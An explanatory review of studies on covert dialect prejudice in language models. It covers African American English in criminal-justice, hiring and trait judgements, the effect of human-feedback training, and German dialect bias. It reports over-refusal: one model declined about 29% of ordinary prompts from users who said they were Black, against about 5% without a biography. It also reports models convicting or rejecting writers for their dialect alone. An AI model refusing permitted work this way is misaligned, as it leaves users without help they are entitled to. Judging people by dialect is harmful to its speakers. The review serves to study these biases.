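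Hofmann and colleagues then compared the scores with a US survey that rates the prestige of occupations from 1 to 9. In the older models, an occupation with a score 0.1 higher had a prestige rating 0.78 points lower on average, and the scores explained about 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5, the same difference in score went with a drop of only 0.09 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3). They didn't test GPT-4 because the analysis needed scores for every occupation. The study therefore provides little evidence that either of the models trained with human feedback matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs.

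There were two experiments on criminal justice. One prompt gave a text as the statement of a person accused of an unspecified crime, and the model's options were "acquitted" and "convicted". The other prompt had the person commit first-degree murder, with a sentence of "life" or "death". The texts were the same tweets as before and had nothing to do with any crime. These are the percentages of convictions and death sentences:

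| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All decisions | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The bottom row has the study's best-known figures, but they mostly reflect the older models' decisions. Judging from the separate conviction rates, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made only about 2% of the decisions in the total. Their conviction gaps were 18.0 and 14.5 percentage points, much larger than the overall gap of 6.6. These gaps are less precise because they rest on fewer decisions, but they were statistically significant. In a similar experiment on intelligence, all five models classified AAE speakers as having a low IQ more often than SAE speakers, with overall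 rates of 67.0% and 60.3%.

A few model versions chose the death penalty more often for SAE texts than for AAE texts. The rates were 28.8% and 24.6% for the smaller version of RoBERTa, and 16.5% and 11.1% for the second-smallest T5.

Models may favour one of the two words whatever the statement says, so Hofmann and colleagues divided each word's probability by its probability with no statement in the prompt, and counted a "conviction" when the result was higher for "convicted" than for "acquitted". Suppose a model gives "convicted" 20% and "acquitted" 10% with no statement, then 22% and 12% with one. "Convicted" is still more likely, but its probability rose by a tenth and that of "acquitted" rose by a fifth, so this counts as an acquittal. The method is good for detecting the influence of dialect, but the conviction percentages don't measure how often the model would convict someone if asked.

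Real decisions would also involve evidence. Hofmann and colleagues left it out to measure the effect of dialect alone, and they oppose using models for such verdicts. They also chose not to have the models write their decisions, partly because some would have refused unless the researchers got past their safeguards. With a full case file, dialect might have a much smaller effect or matter only in close cases, but we can't tell which from this study. The more realistic risk is in hiring, where some companies already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

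### Is it AAE or any unusual English?

A model might associate bad traits with any text that looks unfamiliar or careless. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with a measure called stereotype strength, which is the average q of the adjectives that the 1933 survey linked to African Americans, minus the average q of the other adjectives. A strength of zero means that switching from SAE to AAE doesn't favour the stereotypical adjectives. A strength of 0.10 means that the switch makes them about 11% more likely relative to the others.

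They first tested one feature of AAE at a time in very short phrases, which avoids most of the problems with the translated tweets. Averaged over GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the results were:

| Feature | AAE | SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| "Finna" | she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| "Been" without "has" | she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
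| No "is" or "are" | she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| "Ain't" | she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
| Habitual "stay" | she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| No "-s" on the verb | she sing | she sings | 0.013 |

All eight features of African American English (AAE) had a stereotype strength significantly above zero, and habitual "be" had the strongest effect. Stereotype strength was also higher for sentences with at least three AAE features than for sentences with only one (0.069 against 0.029), in GPT-3.5 as well as the older models. These results are good evidence that the grammar itself affects the models' predictions.

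The next test compared AAE with two other dialects, using the openings of 226 stories in each. Average stereotype strength across the models was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the Indian English result wasn't significant. Hofmann and colleagues expected some effect for Appalachian English because it shares features such as "ain't" with AAE and its speakers face some similar stereotypes. They conclude that the models aren't simply prejudiced against dialects in general. But results varied between models, and in RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, close to AAE's 0.053.

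The last test used SAE tweets damaged by randomly adding, deleting or replacing letters and words, with a 25% chance of changing each word. These texts were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets, yet their stereotype strength was only 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the AAE tweets. If unfamiliar text alone explained the stereotypes, the damaged tweets should have scored higher. An invented error that doesn't occur in AAE, "he am going", had no significant effect.

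Hofmann and colleagues argue that the stereotypes don't reflect a general prejudice against non-standard text, and the higher score for AAE supports them. But text with random errors still triggered the stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE did, ranging from about two thirds as strongly in GPT-2 to about one seventh in T5. The researchers suggest that this is because some random errors, such as a missing "is", resemble AAE. Part of the effect could also come from a general association between messy writing and words like "stupid" or "lazy". None of the comparisons with other dialects or with text containing random errors included GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it's unclear how well the conclusion applies to models trained with human feedback.

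### Larger models

Larger models are better at processing AAE, but this does not necessarily make them fairer to its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues measured processing with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity on AAE tweets fell from 89 for the smallest T5 model to 21 for the largest. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113, while overt stereotype strength fell from 0.088 to −0.091. The negative value means that the largest model associated the 1933 stereotypes less with Black people than with white people.

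RoBERTa followed the same pattern, with covert strength rising from 0.118 to 0.166, but GPT-2 did not. Its covert strength was 0.087 in the smallest version, 0.105 in the second-largest and 0.089 in the largest, and its overt strength showed no clear trend. GPT-3.5, the only model in the largest size class, had the highest covert strength, 0.187. Its training also differed from that of the other models, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of size. The other models had at most about 3 billion parameters.

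The finding that larger models are more covertly prejudiced therefore comes mostly from two families of small models. But later work points the same way. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models grew. The University of Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* reports stronger bias in larger models of the same family. At the least, there is no good reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

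### Before and after human feedback

The study's most influential claim is that human feedback hides prejudice without removing it. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did:

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt favourability | 0.221 or −0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |
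| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |

The first figure has two values because the *Nature* paper prints 0.221 and the preprint prints −0.221. The negative value is almost certainly right, because it fits the published t-statistic of −6.4, while 0.221 would give about −4.2. When the prompt named the race, the adjectives GPT-3 associated with it most strongly were also mostly unfavourable: aggressive, loud, radical, musical and lazy. For GPT-3.5, they were brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative and artistic.

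GPT-3.5's overt judgements were therefore much more favourable than GPT-3's, while its covert judgements were slightly, but not significantly, more favourable. Because the overt judgements improved, the gap between overt and covert favourability widened from 0.93 in GPT-3 (1.37 with the *Nature* figure) to 2.08 in GPT-3.5.

The paper sometimes goes further than this. Its discussion section describes models trained with human feedback as showing stronger covert prejudice. Covert stereotype strength was higher in GPT-3.5, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

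The change in covert favourability was not statistically significant, but each average comes from only nine prompts, so there could still be an effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.58 for the change. Covert judgements could therefore have become noticeably worse, or improved by almost half as much as the overt ones, which rose by 1.27. The results do rule out an improvement as large as the overt one. All nine prompts also went to the same two models, so the results can't show how much the change would vary with other models.

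A bigger problem is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues write that the comparison isolates its effect, but the models' history suggests otherwise. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, describe how OpenAI got from one to the other:

- davinci, the GPT-3 model in the comparison, was the base model of the GPT-3 series.
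- code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, also learned from billions of lines of computer code.
- text-davinci-002 added supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had given top marks.
- text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model in the comparison, added reinforcement learning with reward models.

OpenAI hadn't published the details of how training differed between the two series, so Ye and colleagues could draw only a dashed line between them. The improvement in overt judgements could come from new pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or some mix. The lack of change in covert judgements could also reflect any of these. For example, the new pretraining data may have made those judgements worse and human feedback may have offset this. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would have been a better test of alignment,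 and comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would have come closer to isolating reinforcement learning.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, with the same pretraining data in both versions, but it studied word associations instead of dialect. The base model accepted 49.6% of statements linking Black people to negative concepts, and the aligned model accepted only 8.1%. Another task was to match the words "black" and "white" to negative and positive words, without making clear that they referred to race. There, the aligned model matched "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model and 50% for an unbiased one. This makes it more plausible that alignment can improve overt judgements without improving others. It doesn't show that the same thing happens with AAE, because a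 model may treat the word "black" very differently from a sentence with a habitual "be".

### Why training might miss covert prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues trace covert prejudice to stereotypes in the pretraining text, such as "mock Ebonics", in which people parody AAE to make its speakers look foolish. But the web also contains a lot of overt racism, so this doesn't explain why the models showed so much less overt prejudice.

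According to the study, developers know about overt racism and try to remove it by filtering pretraining text and having raters mark down openly racist answers. Covert racism is less widely known, and common preference datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. Developers also usually tested their models only for overt racism, so they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Kalluri, one of the study's authors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers had either ignored covert racism or been unaware of it.

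This explanation fits how preference training works. A rater can penalise an answer that insults Black people because the insult is in the text. But if a model recommends a job as a cook to someone who writes in AAE, the answer looks reasonable by itself. The rater would notice a problem only by seeing what the model recommends when the same person writes in SAE, and a normal preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

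Hofmann and colleagues didn't test whether training a model on preference pairs that reward equal treatment of the two dialects would reduce covert prejudice. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the feedback lacked the right examples or whether preference training is poorly suited to removing this kind of association. In a commentary on the study, *AI responds with racism to African American English*, Blodgett and Talat (2024) suggest that other kinds of feedback, or other ways of involving people, might work better.

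## Newer models: corrected for names, not for dialect

The newest model in Hofmann and colleagues' study dates from June 2023. Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 newer models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Over more than 4 million judgements, the models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. But all 19 rated people who wrote in AAE as less hireable than people who wrote in SAE.

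### One experiment on names and one on dialect

The names experiment used 211 short self-introductions, such as one in which the writer enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. Törnberg inserted names typical of Black, white, Arab, Asian or Hispanic Americans, with 40 names per group, and changed nothing else. The models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable, intelligent or lazy.

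For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages in SAE and made an AAE version of each by applying nine documented features, including habitual "be" and "ain't". The prompts didn't mention race or dialect. The models answered 14 of the same questions about the introductions. The messages all expressed frustration or confrontation, and the models judged whether they were toxic or angry.

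The results are differences in the share of "yes" answers, so −0.305 means that models said "yes" 30.5 percentage points less often. These are averages over the 19 models, with the number of models that had a gap in that direction:

| Judgement | Black names vs white names | Models | AAE vs SAE | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +0.031 | 19 | −0.305 | 19 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | 15 | −0.774 | 19 |
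| Educated speaker | −0.020 | 15 | −0.688 | 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | 18 | −0.148 | 16 |
| Poor | +0.005 | 12 | +0.078 | 16 |
| Toxic | not tested | | +0.091 | 18 |

AAE writers also came out as less intelligent in 16 of the 19 models, with an average gap of −0.179.

All 19 models leaned towards Black names on hireability, but the gap wasn't statistically significant in any single model. If the models were independent and had no real preference, all 19 would lean the same way only about once in 260,000 experiments. They aren't independent, because they were tested on the same texts and names and were probably trained on similar data. The result is decent evidence of a slight preference for Black names, but weak evidence about its size. The hireability gap for AAE was significant in 14 models.

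The difference in direction between the name and dialect effects is more informative than the difference in size, because an audit that only swapped names would have found no disadvantage for Black applicants in hireability. The tenfold difference in size does not mean that dialect matters ten times as much as a name, since a name is one word and AAE changes the grammar of the whole text.

### What the dialect gaps measure

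The largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. "Professional tone" is partly a question about how formal the language is, and many people would call "ain't" informal without thinking less of the writer. The same may be true of "educated speaker". The rate of "yes" answers to that question was 68.8 points lower for AAE, but the rate for whether the writer had been to university was only 6.1 points lower.

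Hireability and intelligence are more informative because they are judgements about the person. The gap in hireability may still depend partly on register, if a model assumes that applicants should write formally. That assumption does not explain the gap in intelligence, which was significant in 11 models.

Thirty-five pairs is a small sample of a dialect. Törnberg also made the AAE versions by working through a list of features, so they may not be typical of how people write. Törnberg didn't compare AAE with other informal or non-standard English, so the results can't show how much of the gap is specific to AAE. Hofmann and colleagues made such comparisons for older models and found that AAE triggered stronger stereotypes.

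The models also judged texts in batches of ten, drawn at random from both dialects, so they usually saw AAE and SAE together. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models are biased against AAE tweets even when they rate texts separately, but the bias grows when they compare the two dialects directly. The gap of −0.305 may therefore overstate the bias in a system that assesses one applicant at a time, though it could be about right for one that ranks applicants against each other.

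Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested three models on 15 other pairs of AAE and SAE texts. Forced to choose whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE texts and 8 of the 15 SAE texts. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, two small open models, showed little or no difference. The pairs were not perfectly matched ("exhausted" became "tired as hell" in one), and the forced choice left out every ordinary job in between. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Törnberg's 19 models, and it leaned the same way in both studies.

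### Names on full job applications

Törnberg's introductions contain almost nothing an employer would want to know. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested the effect of names in fuller applications. They created pairs of candidates with the same education and work history, changed only the names, and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs for real US job postings.

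GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. A field experiment with human employers at 108 large US companies had found a similar gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant difference.

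These results support Törnberg's finding about names and suggest that the change had happened by 2024, although a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a trend. The preference for Black names also varies. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that open models favoured non-white candidates when a job advert used inclusive language, but penalised them when it used the language of "cultural fit".

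### Correcting the bias that auditors can see

Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that are easiest to detect. An auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in thousands of applications and compare the scores. Testing for dialect bias is harder because someone has to rewrite each text in AAE without changing its meaning. Developers who use such audits to decide what to fix will probably correct name bias before dialect bias.

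The results for other traits fit this explanation. Although Black names raised hireability scores, they lowered self-discipline scores in 18 of 19 models, significantly in seven. Models were also slightly more likely to call people with Black names aggressive. These gaps could have survived a correction aimed at hiring, but a general correction for race should have removed them.

In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names, at 3.01 points. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave the same model real US mortgage applications and changed the neighbourhood of the home instead of the applicant's name. In all 15 combinations of state and minority group, the model rejected an application significantly more often when the home was in a minority neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it rejected 54.7% of applications,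 against 34.0% of the same applications in white neighbourhoods. This suggests that a model can favour minority applicants when their names signal race and penalise them when their neighbourhood does. But lending and hiring are different tasks, and the model might have treated the neighbourhood as information about the property.

The main weakness of this explanation is that Törnberg has no direct evidence about training. The study tested finished models, most of them closed, and didn't compare versions with and without a correction for names.

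### Failing to register race

The other explanation is that alignment makes models less likely to recognise race when it is not obvious, so they don't then apply whatever they have learned about avoiding racist answers. *Aligned but Blind* found evidence for this with the words "black" and "white", which can refer to colour or race. In its word-matching task, Llama 3 70B matched "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time after alignment, more often than before. With names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of the two words, the aligned model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time.

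To see how the model interpreted the words, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They gave it a prompt asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they replaced the activations for the masked word with those that the model had produced for "black" or "white" during the matching task, and measured how the probabilities changed. The score is the increase for "color" minus the increase for "race", so a positive score means that the model treated the word more as a colour:

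| Words in the matching task | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Before alignment, the model leaned very slightly towards race in every case. Afterwards, it treated "black" and "white" as colours unless the context made race clear, and it responded much more strongly to names.

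The researchers then tested whether making the model recognise race would reduce the bias. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from a phrase that was clearly about race and inserted them into the matching task. The share of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced it to 42.4%. But these examples also contained statements about discrimination at work, so they may have taught the model to object to bias as well as to recognise race. Inserting the activations is a cleaner test, so its smaller effect is probably the better estimate of how much recognising race reduces the bias.

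It is also somewhat unclear what the matching task measures. English has many negative uses of "black" that aren't about people, such as "blacklist". A model that reads "black" as a colour and matches it with "guilty" may be repeating those associations. The researchers count any match as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging what a user sees, but it makes the rise to 91.4% weaker evidence that alignment worsens the treatment of Black people.

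If this explanation extends to dialect, an aligned model would process "she be drinking" without representing that the writer may be Black, then judge the writer by stereotypes attached to the grammar. *Aligned but Blind* didn't test this. A clearer signal of the writer's race should then reduce the bias, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that a dialect label made it worse. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a dialect label doesn't name a race.

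Törnberg's explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, mainly because some penalties, such as the one for self-discipline, remained even when a name signalled race. Both explanations could be partly right. Repeating the activation test with AAE sentences would be useful. If the aligned model represented the writer's likely race and still gave a lower score, a failure to represent race couldn't be the cause.

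### When the decision has real evidence

Most of the dialect tests ask a model to judge someone from a sentence or two. The style of writing might matter much less if the model had more facts about the person.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with real complaints to a US financial regulator. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to reflect different ages, education levels, social classes and places, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that gives a probability for each option) then decided whether the bank should pay the customer, take some other action or do nothing.

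On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the models made slightly more generous decisions when the writing style was associated with older, college-educated or wealthier people. But the largest gap in how often customers received money was only 0.47 percentage points, between the college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini. Because that model awarded money in only about 9% of cases, complaints in the high-school style received money about 5% less often than those in the college style.

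The facts of a complaint mattered far more than its style. Priest edited some complaints to strengthen or weaken the customer's case, and each system's results differed between these versions by 49 to 387 times its largest gap between styles. The small style gaps therefore can't be explained by the systems ignoring the text.

Individual decisions varied more than the gap between the styles' overall rates. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rates. If 20 complaints in 1,000 led to money only in the college style and 18 only in the high-school style, 3.8% of decisions would differ, but the gap would be only 0.2 percentage points.

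Most of this instability seems unrelated to social group. In Jev, only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint came from style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. The rest came mainly from which model did the rewriting and how it happened to phrase each version. Two AI auditors flagged important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but excluding the flagged versions barely reduced the instability.

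Priest didn't test AAE or any other dialect, so the 0.5-point limit doesn't apply to AAE speakers. The styles it tested were also a language model's idea of how different groups write. Priest linked the gaps mainly to vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and tried to reduce the gaps by rewriting every complaint in one style. AAE differs from SAE in grammar and probably carries stronger stereotypes than a high-school style, so its effect could well be larger.

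Other studies show that the effect isn't always small when there is plenty of evidence. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work worries and the other by family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more diagnostic errors with the patients' versions. In one case, the clinical version ruled out hallucinations, while the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits". Given the patient's version, most models switched from the correct diagnosis to one defined by visual hallucinations.

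The patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually contained extra details, so voice may not explain the whole gap. The gap still remained when Singh and colleagues adjusted for length and the added medical content. These texts weren't in AAE either, but they show that wording may also affect a decision by causing the model to misinterpret the facts, even if it would not rate the writer unfavorably.

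The effect also depends on the type of decision. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two large open models grade student answers in formal and informal English, and told them to ignore style. Informal English made almost no difference in programming, but in essays it lowered grades by 1.9 points out of 10 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.2 with Qwen 2.5 72B. Judging an argument leaves more room for style to influence the grade than checking whether a program works. Some of the essay penalty may be fair, if the informal versions also made the arguments less clear.

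The same problem can arise in speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though they all read the same script.

None of these studies tests AAE alongside the evidence available in a real decision. The most useful next test would be an audit like Gao and colleagues', with full applications and current models, that keeps the name the same and changes the cover letter from SAE to AAE. For now, Törnberg's −0.305 is good evidence that newer models still judge AAE writers unfairly, but it is a poor estimate of how many jobs those writers would lose as a result.

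## When the prompt states the speaker's race or dialect

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested prompts that state the speaker's race or dialect, and all of them found cases in which this made matters worse. Hofmann and colleagues had concluded that human feedback reduces overt prejudice but leaves covert prejudice in place. If so, stating the speaker's race or dialect should lead a model to judge the speaker more favourably.

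However, they stated the speaker's identity in different ways:

- A race name describes somebody as a member of a racial group, as Hofmann and colleagues' prompts did.
- A dialect label describes the language, as in "This is a tweet written in AAVE" (another name for AAE).
- A self-description comes from the user, as in "I'm Black".

Researchers often call all of these cues "overt" or "explicit", so studies that tested different things can seem to contradict each other.

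### Rating tweets separately and side by side

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and colleagues reused Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs of AAE and SAE tweets. In a variant of matched guise probing, they had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six opposed pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. They ran every rating five times per model and kept the most common score.

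In separate rating, the model sees one tweet at a time. In side-by-side rating, it sees both versions of a tweet and scores them in one answer, much as an employer might use a model to rank two applicants. The researchers ran each format with and without dialect labels.

They measured bias with Cohen's d:

d = mean of (SAE score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The model favours SAE if d is positive for a good trait or negative for a bad one.

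The value of d depends on how consistent the score differences are as well as on their average size. Suppose a model scores four SAE tweets and their AAE versions, and the differences (SAE minus AAE) are 1, 1, 0 and 0 points. The average is 0.5 and d is about 0.87. If the differences are 2, 2, −1 and −1, the average is still 0.5, but d falls to about 0.29 because the model favoured AAE in half of the pairs.

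When the models rated tweets separately and without labels, all three rated the AAE tweets as less articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. The effects for incoherence and unsophistication were also above 0.5 in size. For determination, d was below 0.2 in every model, and most of the other effects in Llama were below 0.5.

Side-by-side rating generally made the effects larger. DeepSeek's rose by 52% on average, and the number of traits with a large effect (which here means above 0.5) went from 8 to 11 out of 12. These are some of the average scores from side-by-side rating:

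| Trait | Llama, SAE | Llama, AAE | GPT, SAE | GPT, AAE | DeepSeek, SAE | DeepSeek, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.70 | 4.11 |
| Politeness | 3.75 | 3.15 | 3.26 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Laziness | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 3.02 |
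| Determination | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

As in Törnberg's study, the gaps for intelligence and laziness are more informative than those for articulation and sophistication, because the latter may partly reflect how formal the tweets are.

At least one figure in the published table must be wrong. GPT's aggression scores for SAE tweets have a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 1.08, a combination that is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The table also shows GPT rating SAE tweets as more incoherent than AAE tweets, while the paper's text reports the opposite. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these two traits, but individual averages may be unreliable.

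A larger d could also come from the format. When a model scores both tweets in one answer, random variation that affects both scores cancels out, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises d. But the gap between the scores also grew. AAE tweets received a 4 for incoherence 769 more times than SAE tweets when rated separately, and 3,226 more times when rated side by side.

It is less certain that the comparison itself caused the increase in bias. The prompt for separate rating refers to "this content", while the answer form for side-by-side rating labels the two tweets "Person 1" and "Person 2", so some of the increase may come from asking the model to judge people instead of texts. Llama also refused about 40% of the separate requests and only 11% of the side-by-side ones, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. In two other Llama models, side-by-side rating didn't consistently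 increase the bias.

### Adding a dialect label

The labelled prompts identified each tweet as SAE or AAVE. In side-by-side rating, these labels increased the bias in DeepSeek and GPT. In separate rating, they reduced the bias in DeepSeek and Llama, while GPT still showed significant bias on almost half of the traits.

Kondapally and colleagues describe this result more broadly than their data support. They write in the abstract that labels worsen the bias, and in the discussion they extend this claim to all models and traits. The results support a worsening in only two of the three models, and only when the model compares the tweets directly. Bias remained pronounced even with labels in the two other Llama models.

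The split may arise because a label can explain spelling and grammar that would otherwise look careless in a single tweet, but makes dialect the most obvious difference between two tweets with the same meaning. The order of the tweets may also have had some effect, since the labelled template puts the SAE tweet first.

In both formats, the labelled AAE tweet was still written in AAE. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a label to text already in the dialect, and can't show the effect of the label alone.

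### Naming a German dialect and writing in it

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested dialect labels alone in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. The study covers seven varieties: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian and Saterfrisian. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, and earlier research found that dialect speakers earn less on average and are at a disadvantage in hiring.

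Every prompt introduced two writers. The naming version described one as writing in standard German and the other as writing in, for example, "Alemannic German dialect", with no sample of either. The usage version gave an unlabeled passage by each writer. The researchers took 50 Wikipedia articles in each dialect, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations.

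They tested ten models on six traits that Germans commonly associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, five for the trait and five for its opposite. The bias score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

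If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 is a perfect match with its reverse.

In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then decided, for example, which one should talk to an employer hiring psychiatrists and which one should talk to an employer hiring farmworkers. A stereotypical choice counted as +1 and the reverse as −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75% of choices were stereotypical.

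Bias was significant in 113 of 120 combinations of model, trait and version in the association task, and in 117 of 120 in the decision task. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for "uneducated" in the decision task, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education about 96% of the time. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the same trait when the prompt included the passages but did not name the dialect.

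Prompts that named the dialect usually produced more bias than prompts written in it. In the association task, 44 of 60 comparisons between the two versions were significant, and naming the dialect produced the higher score in 70% of those. In the decision task, 52 were significant, and naming the dialect produced the higher score in 88%.

GPT-5 Mini, the only proprietary model in the study, was the main exception. In the decision task, its published effect sizes are smaller with labels than with the passages for all six traits, averaging 0.63 with labels and 1.17 with passages. One model isn't enough to show that newer or commercial models respond to labels differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that the finding for open models applies to them.

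Like Hofmann and colleagues, Bui and colleagues checked whether the models were only reacting to odd-looking text. They altered about half the words in the standard German passages at random and compared the altered text with real dialect. All the models were more biased against the dialect than against the altered text, except on friendliness. The dialect was also easier for the models to predict. In the usage version of the decision task, the larger model in a family was more biased in all 22 significant comparisons.

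The friendliness results differed by task. According to surveys, Germans think of dialect speakers as friendlier. The models' decisions matched this view, but in the association task, nine of the 14 significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendly adjectives.

The difference between naming and usage may not show that the models have a stronger prejudice against the label. In the naming version, the prompt gives only a label for each writer. The usage version also includes an encyclopedia article by each writer, which is some evidence of education and might weaken the stereotype. Forcing a choice can also increase the measured bias, because the model must separate the two writers somehow. When the researchers let most of the models answer "both" or "none", the usage bias shrank but didn't disappear.

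German dialects aren't associated with a racial group the way AAE is, so whatever developers have done to stop models from insulting racial groups gives little protection to someone described as writing in Bavarian. The study is therefore good evidence that stating a speaker's background doesn't generally reduce bias, but weak evidence about what happens when a prompt names a race.

### When users describe themselves

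In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had users state their identity in the prompt. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a set of Wikipedia sentence openings that researchers use to study bias. One reads "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of". They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond in one short sentence, and collected more than 24,000 responses.

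Some prompts included a biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and continued in SAE. Others had no biography but gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish. The control was a plain SAE instruction with no biography. Qwen never refused, so these results are for Gemma alone:

| Instruction | Responses counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| SAE, "I'm Black" | 28.9% |
| SAE, "I'm White" | 20.7% |
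| SAE, "I'm Singaporean" | 18.8% |
| SAE, no biography (control) | 4.5% |
| AAE, no biography | 5.4% |
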